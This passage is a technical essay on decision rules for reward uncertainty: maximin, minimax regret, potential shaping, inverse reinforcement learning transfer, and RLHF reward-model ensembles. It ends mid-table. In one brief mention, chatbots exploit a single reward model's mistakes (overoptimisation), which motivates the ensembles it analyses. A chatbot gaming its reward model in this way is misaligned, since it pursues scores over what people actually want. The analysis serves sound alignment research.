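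The entries for Hurwicz's rule assume that the best and worst results both have nonzero weight. Hurwicz characterised only the wider family of rules it belongs to, and *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) credits Milnor with first characterising the rule itself.

Column linearity is the same property as immunity to offsets. Puppe and Schlag think it has little intuitive appeal, and they follow Herman Chernoff in using an independence axiom instead. The axiom covers cases where the agent will face its present menu only with some probability, and will otherwise get a result that depends on the state but not on its choice. It requires the agent to rank the options as it would if it were sure to face the menu. For reward functions, column linearity has a more direct justification. If two versions of R_i differ only in an offset that carries no information about what people want, then a rule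 that treats them differently depends on how somebody happened to write the function.

Column linearity leads to the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities, only if row adjunction is among the other conditions. Minimax regret is not subject to this result because its ranking of options can change when the set of available options changes.

Giving every reward function equal probability can make the expected-value choice depend on shaped copies. Suppose an agent's set contains R_1, a shaped copy of R_1, and R_2, each with a probability of one third. Apart from a shared constant, A now scores 20/3, B scores 6 and C scores 8/3, so the choice moves from B to A. The copy adds no information about which behaviour is better, but it doubles the weight of R_1 relative to R_2. The agent can avoid this by grouping equivalent reward functions before assigning probabilities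 to the groups, but it then has to recognise the copies, which minimax regret doesn't require.

Row adjunction and column linearity together lead to equal probabilities, which violate column duplication, so no rule with the common properties can satisfy all four axioms. Anyone who wants a rule unaffected by offsets must accept one that depends on which options are available, depends on how many copies of a hypothesis the set contains, or assigns the hypotheses unequal probabilities.

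Puppe and Schlag's result about payoff ranges that do not overlap also applies to the axioms for minimax regret, so shaping can weaken the axiomatic case for the rule without changing what it chooses. In the example, the ranges no longer overlap when Φ_2 is set to 10. The regrets stay the same, so the minimax regret choice does too, but the axioms no longer require that rule.

### Dependence on the menu

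Suppose the agent gains a new policy D, with returns of 15 under R_1 and −10 under R_2. The best return under R_1 rises from 10 to 15, so the regret of every old policy under R_1 goes up by 5.

| Policy | Regret under R_1 | Regret under R_2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| C | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 18 | 18 |

With D added, an agent that cannot randomise picks A instead of B, even though D is the worst of the four by this measure and the agent never picks it. If the agent can randomise, its probability of picking A rises from 0.2 to 0.7, and it otherwise picks B. Maximin picks B with or without D.

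Adding D changes the choice in the same way that an offset does under maximin. Minimax regret sets the zero of R_1 at its best available return, so adding D raises the offset of R_1 from 10 to 15, while the offset of R_2 stays at 8. The difference between the offsets grows from 2 to 7, and an agent that cannot randomise switches from B to A once the difference passes 6. Minimax regret therefore removes the designer's influence over the zero but makes the zero depend on which policies are available.

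Under minimax regret, a new option can change the ranking of the old ones only if it is the unique best in some state, a condition included in Puppe and Schlag's characterisation of the rule. A policy with returns of 9 and −50, for example, would not change the ranking. They also discuss a less familiar rule, maximin joy, which measures each return from the worst available option instead of the best. Offsets cancel there too, and only an option that is the unique worst in some state can change the ranking. In the example, D is the unique worst under R_2, and the choice under maximin joy also changes from B to A.

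Chernoff considered menu dependence a serious objection to minimax regret. Savage illustrates it with a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken. Savage accepts that it would be absurd to say that such a rule finds the best option, but he knows of nobody who claims this. He regards minimax regret as a practical rule of thumb for when probabilities are too vague to use. He also suggests that menu dependence looks more natural in a group whose members disagree about the probabilities. A banquet committee that has nearly settled on chicken might well compromise on duck when it learns that goose is available.

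Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses menu dependence to identify ambiguity. An agent whose choices shift in this way does not have a single probability distribution in mind. Menu dependence can still be harmful, because anyone who controls which policies a minimax regret agent may consider, even policies it will never use, can influence what it does.

Savage also criticises minimax regret for ignoring how plausible each state is. A follower of the rule who was offered an even bet on whether the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970 would toss a coin to decide whether to take it. Savage expected his readers to see a bet against obsolescence as a very sound investment. A hypothesis that nobody takes seriously can influence the choice as much as a plausible one, and cancelling the offsets does not change this.

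### Offsets and the value of information

Savage thought minimax regret was imperfect, but he called maximin "utterly untenable" for statistics because following it can mean ignoring evidence. In his example, someone suspects that a ladder is defective. Buying a new one has a payoff of −1. Using the old one has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, the person buys a new ladder even if a free test of the old one is available, because no way of using the test guarantees more than −1 if the ladder is defective.

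The test does affect minimax regret. Without it, the lowest the owner can get the largest regret is about 1.64, by buying a new ladder with probability 9/11. If the test is right nine times out of ten, using the old ladder only when it passes gives a regret of 0.9 if the ladder is defective and 0.2 if it is sound.

In the same way, an offset can make a maximin agent stop asking about its reward function. Suppose the agent in the original example can give up 1 unit of reward to learn which hypothesis is right, and then choose A or C accordingly. This plan earns 9 under R_1 and 7 under R_2. A maximin agent that cannot randomise will ask, because the plan's worst return of 7 is better than B's 6. With Φ_1 = 10, the plan earns −1 and 7, so the agent instead chooses A, whose worst return is 0, without asking. Under minimax regret, asking has a regret of 1 under both hypotheses and is the best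 choice whatever the shaping.

### Minimax regret in decision processes

Regan and Boutilier provided much of the early practical argument for using minimax regret in Markov decision processes. They consider an agent that knows only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state and can ask the user questions to narrow them.

They compute the policy by treating the problem as a contest with an adversary:

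1. Start with a small collection of reward functions that the adversary might choose, each paired with a rival policy.
2. Find the policy whose largest regret against this collection is smallest. This is a linear programme, because a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that reflect how often the policy takes each action in each state.
3. Search the full set for the reward function and rival policy that give this policy its largest regret.
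4. If this regret is no larger than the value found in step 2, stop. Otherwise, add the new pair to the collection and go back to step 2.

The third step is slow because it needs a mixed-integer programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Exact solutions are therefore practical only for small problems, so Regan and Boutilier also tried dropping the whole-number requirement. The average error in their tests was well under 10%. Maximin was considerably faster to compute because it needs only a pair of linear programmes.

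Each question has the form "is this reward at least b?". The most successful method asked about rewards that were both uncertain and important, either to the current policy or to the adversary's. On 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, it reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. By then it had found an optimal policy, although the intervals of uncertainty still added up to 67.8% of their original length.

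Regan and Boutilier then tested a problem with 90 states and 10 actions, in which a system divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. With the regret method, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These covered about 12% of the 900 unknown rewards, compared with just over 68% when the questions were chosen using maximin. On the random problems, the regret method gave better worst-case returns than the maximin methods, except at the very start, because its questions were more useful.

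These results support using regret to choose which questions to ask, but they don't test whether regret is unaffected by offsets. Questions about whether a reward is at least b assume a fixed zero, and so do the bounds. For a learned reward function with an arbitrary zero, questions that compare policies or complete trajectories would be more suitable. Regan and Boutilier suggest both for future work.

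Later researchers concentrated on how hard minimax regret is to compute. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that finding the minimax regret policy is NP-hard when the candidates form a continuous set with linear bounds, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. One approach starts by listing every policy that is optimal for at least one candidate. Each of these policies is optimal throughout some region of the set, and Oh and Kim's algorithm moves between neighbouring regions until it has found them all. In their experiments, it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier.

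Minimising the largest regret over a short list of reward hypotheses in a single known environment is much easier if the agent may randomise. It can solve the environment once for each hypothesis to find the best return under each, then use these returns in a single linear programme to find the policy.

The difficulty returns if the policy must be deterministic and the candidates may also differ in how the environment behaves. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* that finding even one deterministic policy that minimizes maximum regret is then NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of decision processes, one for each clause, so that a policy has zero regret in all of them exactly when it represents a solution. Offsets still cancel, because each candidate's regret compares policies within that candidate's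 own environment.

Lutz and colleagues also present an exact algorithm, KAPS, which rules out groups of policies once it shows that none improves on the best found so far. With a limit of five minutes per problem, KAPS found the lowest regret of any method on 11 of 13 test problems and came within 0.01 of it on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on 9, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

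KAPS can also prepare several policies in advance, for cases where someone will learn the correct candidate shortly before the agent acts. Adding a second policy consistently gave the largest improvement, and it removed all regret in a power-management problem and a small navigation task. In the A, B, C example, preparing both A and C would reduce the largest regret from 4 to 0.

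## When more than the starting offset matters: per-step minima, replanning and new environments

Shaping a hypothesis lowers all its returns by the potential at the starting state, provided the agent sums that hypothesis's rewards over a complete run in the designer's intended environment before comparing it with the others. Many agents instead compare hypotheses at every step, replan partway through a run, stop counting rewards after a fixed number of steps, or use a learned reward in a new environment. The potential at later states can then change what they do, sometimes even under minimax regret.

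### Taking the worst case at every step

Suppose a robot starts in a hallway and can move freely between the hallway and a balcony. Both of its reward hypotheses give zero reward for everything. If we shape R_1 with a potential of 1 on the balcony and 0 in the hallway, with γ = 0.9, every policy still has a return of 0 under both hypotheses because the potential at the start is 0. Maximin therefore ranks all policies equally.

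A robot that scores each step by the lower of its two rewards, and then adds up the scores, is not indifferent.

| Step | Shaped R_1 | R_2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hallway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hallway to balcony | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the balcony | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Balcony to hallway | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the robot goes to the balcony, it loses 0.9 after discounting, whether it stays there (0.1 on every step after the first) or comes straight back (1 on the second step). It therefore never leaves the hallway, although staying there is no better than leaving under either hypothesis. It would still stay in the hallway if both hypotheses gave a reward of 0.8 for stepping onto the balcony.

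Under R_1, the 0.9 reward for entering the balcony exactly offsets the losses that follow. Taking the minimum at each step removes this gain but keeps the losses. A potential of −1 has the same effect, because R_1 then subtracts 0.9 on entry and adds it back later, and the minimum leaves out the later gain. The total loss also depends on how the robot moves (it is about 4.7 if the robot goes back and forth forever), so no single offset describes it.

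The per-step minimum is popular because taking the lowest reward at each step gives one ordinary reward function, which any standard algorithm can optimise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took minima this way in their experiments on inverse reward design. It is also the right calculation if the reward function can change from one step to the next. If a single fixed hypothesis is right but the agent doesn't know which, the per-step minimum guards against a mixture of rewards that no hypothesis describes. Its total is then a lower bound on the true worst-case return, and the potentials determine how far below the true value it falls.

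A step-by-step worst case has this problem only if the candidates have different potentials. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common set-up in which the agent starts from one estimated reward function and maximises its worst-case return over all functions within some distance of the estimate. Suppose the reward for every transition can be wrong by up to ε, independently of the others. The worst case then lowers every step's reward by ε and every policy's return by ε/(1 − γ), so the choice of policy doesn't change. Shaping the estimate adds the same shaping term to every function in the set, so they all get the same offset.

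### Planning again on the way

A potential that is zero at the start can also make a maximin agent abandon its own plan. Suppose the agent first takes one step, for no reward, to a landing where it chooses among A, B and C. Counted from the landing, their returns under R_1 and R_2 are the same as in the earlier example: 10 and 0 for A, 6 and 6 for B, 0 and 8 for C. Let Φ_1 be 0 at the start and 10 at the landing, with γ = 0.9. Each pair in the table gives the return under the shaped R_1 and then under R_2.

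| Policy | Seen from the start | Seen from the landing, future rewards only | Seen from the landing, past rewards included |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |
| B | 5.4, 5.4 | −4, 6 | 6, 6 |
| C | 0, 7.2 | −10, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Maximin choice | B | A | B |

At the start, the agent plans to do B. When it reaches the landing and plans again from there, it switches to A, although it has learned nothing new. It switches because it now compares only the remaining returns, which leave out the 9 it earned under the shaped R_1 for the step to the landing.

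Counting the reward already earned under each hypothesis repairs this. When a run has reached state s_t after t steps, shaping has changed its total so far by γ^t Φ_i(s_t) − Φ_i(s_0). The return still to come, counted from s_t, is lower by Φ_i(s_t), and discounting it back to the start turns this into γ^t Φ_i(s_t). If G_i is the reward so far under hypothesis i, the agent should therefore compare hypotheses by

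G_i + γ^t × (the return under R_i from s_t onwards).

The potential at s_t cancels, which leaves only the starting offset. The table's last column shows this sum divided by γ^t, so the 9 already earned under R_1 counts as 10. The agent has to keep a running total for every hypothesis, which makes its choice at the landing depend on how it got there.

Better data would not necessarily prevent the reversal, because even exact reports of a trajectory's return cannot rule out potentials like this one, which are zero at the start. A learned reward could therefore have the right zero point for a plan made at the start but the wrong one for a plan made at the landing.

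Running totals remove only the effect of shaping. A maximin agent may still abandon its plan when outcomes are random. Suppose a fair coin sends it to one of two rooms. In the first, it can earn either 10 under R_1 and 0 under R_2, or 4 under both. In the second, it can earn either 0 under R_1 and 10 under R_2, or 4 under both. The best plan is to take the uneven option in either room, for an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses. Once the agent is in a room, however, the uneven option has a worst-case return of 0, so it takes the 4. Running totals don't change this choice, because there is no shaping potential to cancel and the agent has earned nothing yet. To keep to the plan, it would have to count what it would have earned in the room it didn't enter.

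The potential at the landing doesn't cause this problem for minimax regret, because it lowers the best return from there by the same amount as all the others. But an agent using minimax regret can still change its plan when an option disappears. Suppose a different first step would have led to policy D, with returns of 15 and −10. At the start, an agent that cannot randomise plans to do A, because D raises the best return under R_1. At the landing, D is no longer available, so the agent switches to B if it recalculates regret. It can avoid this by continuing to measure regret against the best return available from the start, and by including past rewards, as a maximin agent should.

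### Stopping the count early

If the agent adds up rewards for only T steps, the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) can differ between policies and change their regrets.

With no discounting, the leftover is the potential of the final state. Suppose A, B and C finish in three different rooms, and Φ_1 is 8 in the room where C finishes and 0 everywhere else. C's return under R_1 rises from 0 to 8, which reduces its largest regret from 10 to 2. Minimax regret now picks C instead of B, whose largest regret is 4. If the potential in C's room were above 10, C would be the best policy under R_1.

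Discounting limits how much the leftovers can change regret, especially when the agent looks far ahead. The leftovers of two policies can differ by at most γ^T times the gap between the highest and lowest values of Φ_i, so no regret under hypothesis i can change by more than that. To raise C's return by 8 with γ = 0.9, the potential in its final room would have to be about 23 if T is 10, and about 1,550 if T is 50.

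The usual remedy is to treat the final potential as zero, whatever state the episode ends in. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits this to Grzes (2017). It works even if episodes end at different times. The shaped return again differs from the original only by the starting offset, so minimax regret is unaffected and maximin is as sensitive to that offset as before. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes the same condition in its definition of shaping for fixed-length tasks, where the potential may vary with time but must be zero after the last step.

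The remedy, setting Φ to zero, is easy for designers who add the potential themselves. It is much harder when a reward is learned, for example from long demonstrations, and then given to an agent that plans ten steps ahead, because nobody knows which part of the learned reward is potential.

A change of discount factor causes similar trouble. If the shaping uses γ_1 but the agent discounts at γ_2, the cancellation is incomplete, and the shaping adds

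−Φ(s_0) + (γ_1 − γ_2) × [Φ(s_1) + γ_2 Φ(s_2) + γ_2² Φ(s_3) + …]

to the return. The potential now acts as a reward or a penalty for visiting states. Take a zero reward, shape it with γ_1 = 0.9 and a potential of 10 in one room, and let the agent discount at 0.99. If it enters that room on its first step and stays, its return is −90, while a policy that never goes near the room gets 0. Skalse and Abate prove that this defeats a whole class of data. In any non-trivial environment, a source of evidence that cannot detect shaping at one discount factor cannot guarantee the right optimal policies at another.

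### When actions lead somewhere new

Regret is most vulnerable to shaping when the environment changes and the reward function depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent can go left into room X or right into room Y, and then stays in that room forever. The true reward is zero, the shaping potential is Φ(X) = 10 and zero elsewhere, and γ = 0.9. The shaped reward, written as a function of state and action, is 9 for going left, 0 for going right, −1 for each step in X, and 0 for each step in Y. The losses in X add up to 9 after discounting, so both actions have a return of zero.

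If the destinations are swapped, so that left leads to Y and right leads to X, but the reward function stays the same, going left still earns 9 and no losses follow. Going right earns nothing and leads to the losses in X. The returns are 9 and −9, so going right has a regret of 18 under a hypothesis that was meant to be indifferent.

This can reverse the minimax regret choice. Let R_1 be the shaped zero reward, and suppose that under R_2 going right is worth 5 more than going left after the swap. If R_1 were the unshaped zero reward, the agent would go right and have no regret under either hypothesis. With the shaped version, the maximum regret is 18 for going right and 5 for going left, so the agent goes left. An agent that can randomise goes left with probability 18/23 (about 0.78).

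The potential in X could have been any number k. If k is positive, going right has a regret of 1.8k, and if k is negative, going left has a regret of 1.8|k|. If an agent includes all these versions in its set, its worst-case regret is unlimited under every policy, including randomised ones. Including every shaped copy did not affect minimax regret in a fixed environment, but in a new environment it makes all policies tie, as it always did under maximin.

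### Regret over every reward that fits

Lazzati and Metelli studied this problem in two papers in 2025. In the first, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, they minimise the largest loss over the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the evidence. For planning in an environment with new dynamics, the loss is regret in that environment. The smallest achievable worst-case loss, which they call the uninformativeness of the evidence, also shows how little can be learned about the task from the evidence.

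Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another, which is a simpler task than planning. It finds the lowest and highest differences in return that the feasible rewards allow and reports the midpoint. In a small driving example, a simulated person valued three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm received six pieces of evidence about these values. The feasible differences in return between always steering right and always steering left ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. Offsets cancel when one return is subtracted from another, so they cannot affect this estimate. The interval does depend on restricting every reward to between 0 and 1, since a wider range could only lengthen it.

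Planning under new dynamics requires some restriction on the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give an example in which every policy has unbounded worst-case regret without one. An expert demonstrates one of three actions in a start state. One reward function that fits the demonstration gives 0 for all three actions and k for each step in a second state. In the new environment, another action leads to the second state but the demonstrated action does not. Repeating the demonstration therefore has a regret of γk/(1 − γ), or 9k at γ = 0.9, and k can be arbitrarily large. A different reward function that fits produces unbounded regret for every other policy.

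The reward that defeats the demonstrated action makes all policies optimal in the training environment. The same paper uses the result that any such reward is a zero reward plus potential shaping, so the example works for the same reason as the swapped rooms. More demonstrations in the same environment would not help, because a shaped zero reward fits anything an optimal expert might do there.

Lazzati and Metelli keep the regret finite by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 for each state and action. They point out that it is unclear what bias this introduces compared with any other bounded set. Moving the range, for example to between 0 and 1, does not change the agent's choice if the demonstrator is optimal and the task never ends, because halving a reward and adding 0.5 keeps its fit with the demonstrations and halves every regret. But a limit that treats potentials and genuine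 preferences differently can change the agent's choice. In the swapped rooms, suppose the candidates are R_2 and every shaped zero reward with Φ(X) between 0 and K. An agent that cannot randomise goes right if K is below about 2.8 and left if K is above that, and the demonstrations give no information about K.

They prove a related bias for methods that average over rewards. Treating all rewards in the box as equally likely does not make all policies equally likely to be optimal. Suppose there are two states and two actions. In the first state the agent can stay or move to the second, where both actions keep it there. If γ is close to 1, the policy of staying in the first state and taking a particular action in the second is optimal with probability 1/6, because three of the rewards must fall in one particular order out of six. An even-handed prior over the four deterministic policies would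 give it 1/4.

Their alternative is to limit the best achievable values and the advantages, meaning how much each action loses compared with the best one. With suitable limits, each deterministic policy gets an equal share of the set. They then optimise the average of the feasible rewards. For an optimal expert, up to scale and a constant, this average is 1 for the demonstrated action and 0 for the others in the states the expert visits. The potentials average out to zero. But the equal shares hold in the training environment and may fail in a new one, where the choice of potential then matters. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the directions of movement in a simulated grid, their policies largely replayed the expert's actions. If the expert had walked right to reach something, the imitator would walk left.

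### Rewards that transfer

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) uses a simple example to show that a learned reward can fail in a new environment. An agent repeatedly goes from a start state to A or B and back. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. A learner could instead recover a reward that gives 1 for the action leading to A, −1 for the action leading to B, and 0 for returning. With no discounting, this is the original reward shaped by potentials of 1 at A and −1 at B. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour until the destinations of the two actions are swapped. An agent following the learned reward then goes to B every time, and its true loss grows without limit.

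One way to avoid this problem is to let the reward depend on the next state as well. Arriving in X then earns the 9, whichever action leads there, and both actions in the two-room example have a return of zero after the swap. Jenner and colleagues stress that shaping in this form is harmless under any dynamics. This protects a designer who writes the shaping by hand, but it helps less when the reward is learned. Left never led to Y in training, so the data don't constrain the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for many kinds of data, including noisy demonstrations, a reward that fits the data can have any expected value for each state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

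Fu and colleagues instead made the reward depend only on the current state. Shaping adds different amounts to actions that lead to states with different potentials, which a reward on the current state alone cannot do. If enough pairs of states can follow from a common state, the potential must therefore be the same everywhere. The learned reward then matches the true one up to a constant, provided that the true reward also depends only on the state. They also state as a theorem that a reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state, even when rewards are allowed to depend on the next state. Their proof covers only rewards on states and actions, and ordinary potential shaping is a counterexample to the wider claim.

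Their algorithm, AIRL, trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The classifier learns one function for the reward and another for the potential, so that the potential can absorb the shaping. In random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the version with rewards on states recovered the true reward and behaved optimally after the dynamics changed. The version with rewards on states and actions recovered the expert's advantages instead, and did only slightly better than random behaviour. The averaging method of Lazzati and Metelli produces the same kind of reward as this second version when the expert maximises entropy. They acknowledge that such a reward fails when the dynamics change, but defend it as the best average choice when no further assumptions are available.

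AIRL also learned to move a simulated four-legged robot after the experimenters shrank and disabled two of its legs. It scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward and −59 for a policy copied from the original robot. But when the environment stayed the same, restricting rewards to states lowered AIRL's score on a simulated running task from 1,840 to 892.

Another remedy is to watch the expert in more than one environment, because a potential that fits the behaviour under one set of dynamics often fails to fit under another. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts a 2023 proof by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that knowing the expert's reward up to a constant is necessary and sufficient for the learner to transfer exactly to a set of dynamics that includes small variations in every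 direction.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to use when demonstrations are hard to get. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where they would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about it. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. They also prove that the largest loss across the available dynamics falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. For dynamics outside that set, some error can remain however much data is collected, because some parts of the reward never affected the expert's behaviour.

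Transfer experiments can therefore make regret safe to use, but they do not fix the reward's zero point, which maximin depends on. Knowing a reward up to a constant per step is enough to find the best policy under any dynamics. But at γ = 0.9, a constant of 1 adds 10 to every return, which is enough to change the maximin choice in the A, B, C example.

### Long-run average reward

In tasks that never end, some agents maximise their average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. With no discount factor, the shaping term is Φ(s') − Φ(s), and over T steps these terms add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). If Φ is bounded, this sum divided by T goes to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore does not change any policy's average reward, so it does not change even the maximin choice. Replanning later makes no difference, because the potential at the new starting state also goes to zero when divided by T.

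If an agent maximizes long-run average reward, the shaping must use a discount factor of 1. In the cleaning example, a potential of 5 in the kitchen, applied with γ = 0.9, reduced the reward for each later step there from 1 to 0.5. In a discounted return, the extra reward on the first step made up for this. But the first step doesn't affect a long-run average, so the kitchen and the study would both average 0.5, and the agent would no longer prefer the kitchen.

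Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every policy's long-run average by c. If the numbers for A, B and C are averages, subtracting 10 per step from R_1 moves the maximin choice from B to A, just as an offset of 10 did before. In the discounted case, such a constant was a form of potential shaping. With a discount factor of 1 it is not, because shaping terms add up to zero around any loop of states and a nonzero constant does not. Long-run averages therefore remove the effect of potentials but not of constants, while regret removes both.

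## Learned reward models with arbitrary constants

Chatbot developers rely heavily on learned rewards because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. They collect people's preferences between answers, train a neural network called a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Because a chatbot can learn to exploit the mistakes of a single reward model, some researchers train several and use a cautious combination of their scores, such as the lowest. Each reward model then acts as a reward hypothesis whose zero point is not determined by the preference data.

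### What pairwise preferences leave open

A typical training example contains a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label recording which response someone preferred. The reward model gives each response y a score r(x,y), and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2) = σ(r(x,y_1) − r(x,y_2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

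Adding a number C(x) to the score of every response to x leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the data cannot determine C(x). Doubling all the scores, however, would change a prediction of 73% to 88%, so the data do constrain the scale.

Answering a prompt x is a one-step task that starts at the prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to the reward for every answer is potential shaping, with a potential of −C(x) at the start and zero at the end. Comparisons between answers to different prompts would tie their constants together, but people rarely make them, so every prompt has its own free constant.

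Training doesn't push a prompt's constant towards any natural value. Each comparison pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down by equal amounts. If every score were adjusted separately, the total for a prompt would stay at its random starting value. In a network, the scores share parameters, so an update for one prompt also moves the scores for others, and the constants drift.

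Arbitrary constants are harmless with a single reward model, as shaping a single hypothesis always is. They don't affect best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n responses and returns the one with the highest score. They also don't affect reinforcement learning, in which developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy (the KL penalty).

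### Taking the lowest score

Suppose two reward models score three responses to the same prompt, and the chatbot returns the response whose lower score is highest.

| | First response | Second response | Third response | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | First |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | Third |
| Lower score | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second |
| Lower score, with 3 subtracted from model 1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | First |
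| Lower score, with 3 subtracted from model 2 | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | Third |

All the predicted preferences stay the same. Model 1 still gives the first response a 73% chance of beating the second, and model 2 still gives it 18%. A test of how well the models predict preferences would therefore not detect the change. Subtracting more than 1 from model 1, or more than 1.5 from model 2, changes the choice.

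Taking the lower score for each response differs from maximin over policies, which compares average scores across all prompts. Suppose every prompt is like this one, except that model 1's scores are 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest. The errors cancel in model 1's average for any policy, so maximin over policies is unaffected. The response-by-response minimum selects the third response on the first half and the first response on the second half. If the constants vary widely, the model with the lowest constant on a prompt effectively determines the choice there.

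The median has a similar problem. With three models, lowering one model's rewards far enough turns the median into the minimum of the other two, and raising them far enough turns it into their maximum. The mean avoids this problem because it is expected value with equal probabilities.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) argues for using the minimum score across models, on the grounds that it prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. But whether a model overestimates the true reward depends on the zero point of each. Subtracting 100 from all of a model's scores would stop it from overestimating anything, but it would still make the same mistakes about which response is better.

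The constants also matter if the two models represent two groups of users and the developer wants to maximise the average score of the worse-off group. In the example, subtracting 3 from either group's model gives that group its favourite response. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it is the same for both groups. A developer who instead minimises the worst group's prediction error avoids the problem, since that error depends only on differences between scores.

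### Penalising disagreement

Mean minus standard deviation, one of the offset-sensitive rules described earlier, penalises disagreement between the models. With two models that give scores a and b, the mean is (a + b)/2 and the population standard deviation is |a − b|/2. The mean minus one standard deviation is therefore

(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2 = min(a, b).

So this rule makes the same three choices as the minimum in the table. With the sample standard deviation, which is |a − b|/√2 for two models, the score is below the minimum whenever a and b differ.

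Coste and colleagues also define a rule that scores each response by its mean reward across the models minus λ times the variance. Changing the constant in one model can make this rule pick a response that scores lower than another under every model, which cannot happen when responses are ranked by their minimum reward. Suppose λ is 1, response P scores 1 under model 1 and −3 under model 2, and response Q scores 2 under both. The rule picks Q, with a score of 2 against −5 for P. If we subtract 4 from model 1, P scores −3 under both models and has no variance, while Q scores −2 and 2 and has a variance of 4. The rule now gives P a score of −3 and Q a score of −4, so it picks P, although Q still scores higher under both models.

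Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from one formula. It gives a response with scores r_1 to r_K the combined score

−β log[ (e^(−r_1/β) + … + e^(−r_K/β)) / K ].

The result is close to the mean when β is large and close to the minimum when β is small. The variance rule is exact if the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed, and approximate otherwise.

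In the formula, subtracting c from model i's score multiplies its term by e^(c/β), which has the same effect as including e^(c/β) copies of that model in the ensemble. With β at 0.5, an offset of 3 gives one model the weight of about 400. Even so, the full formula never ranks a response above one that every model scores higher, because the combined score rises whenever any individual score does. The variance approximation lacks this guarantee, but Hahami and colleagues recommend it as the default for small ensembles because the full formula is sensitive to single low scores.

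### Eisenstein's penalty

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, identified the problem in an early study of reward-model ensembles. If the models choose different values of C(x), they write, "order statistics like median and minimum are meaningless". Their remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss,

η × (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other one, and η is 0.01. The penalty is zero when the two scores are equal and opposite, so it pulls the zero of each model to the midpoint between the two responses. If the data contains several comparisons for one prompt, the zero settles near the average of their midpoints.

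This zero depends on which responses people compared. In the example above, centring both models on any two of the three responses leaves the second response as the choice. Suppose instead that people had compared the first response with a fourth, which model 1 scores at 3 and model 2 at −1. The midpoints are then 2.5 for model 1 and −0.5 for model 2. Centring gives the original three responses scores of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 under model 1, and 0.5, 2 and 2.5 under model 2, so the first response has the highest minimum. A new prompt has no comparisons to centre on, so the constants match only if the models extrapolate in similar ways.

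Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles built from the T5 family of language models. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. It let them compare ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds against ensembles of five that shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning.

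Two of the three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, used reward models trained on pairwise preferences. The third rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with their source, and its reward models were trained on labels for individual examples. These labels fix the constant, so those models needed no penalty.

The next table shows best-of-n sampling results for the ensembles with different pretraining, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant. Each figure is the percentage of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the chosen response above one from the starting policy.

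| Task and model size | Mean | Mean minus standard deviation | Median | Minimum | Single model |
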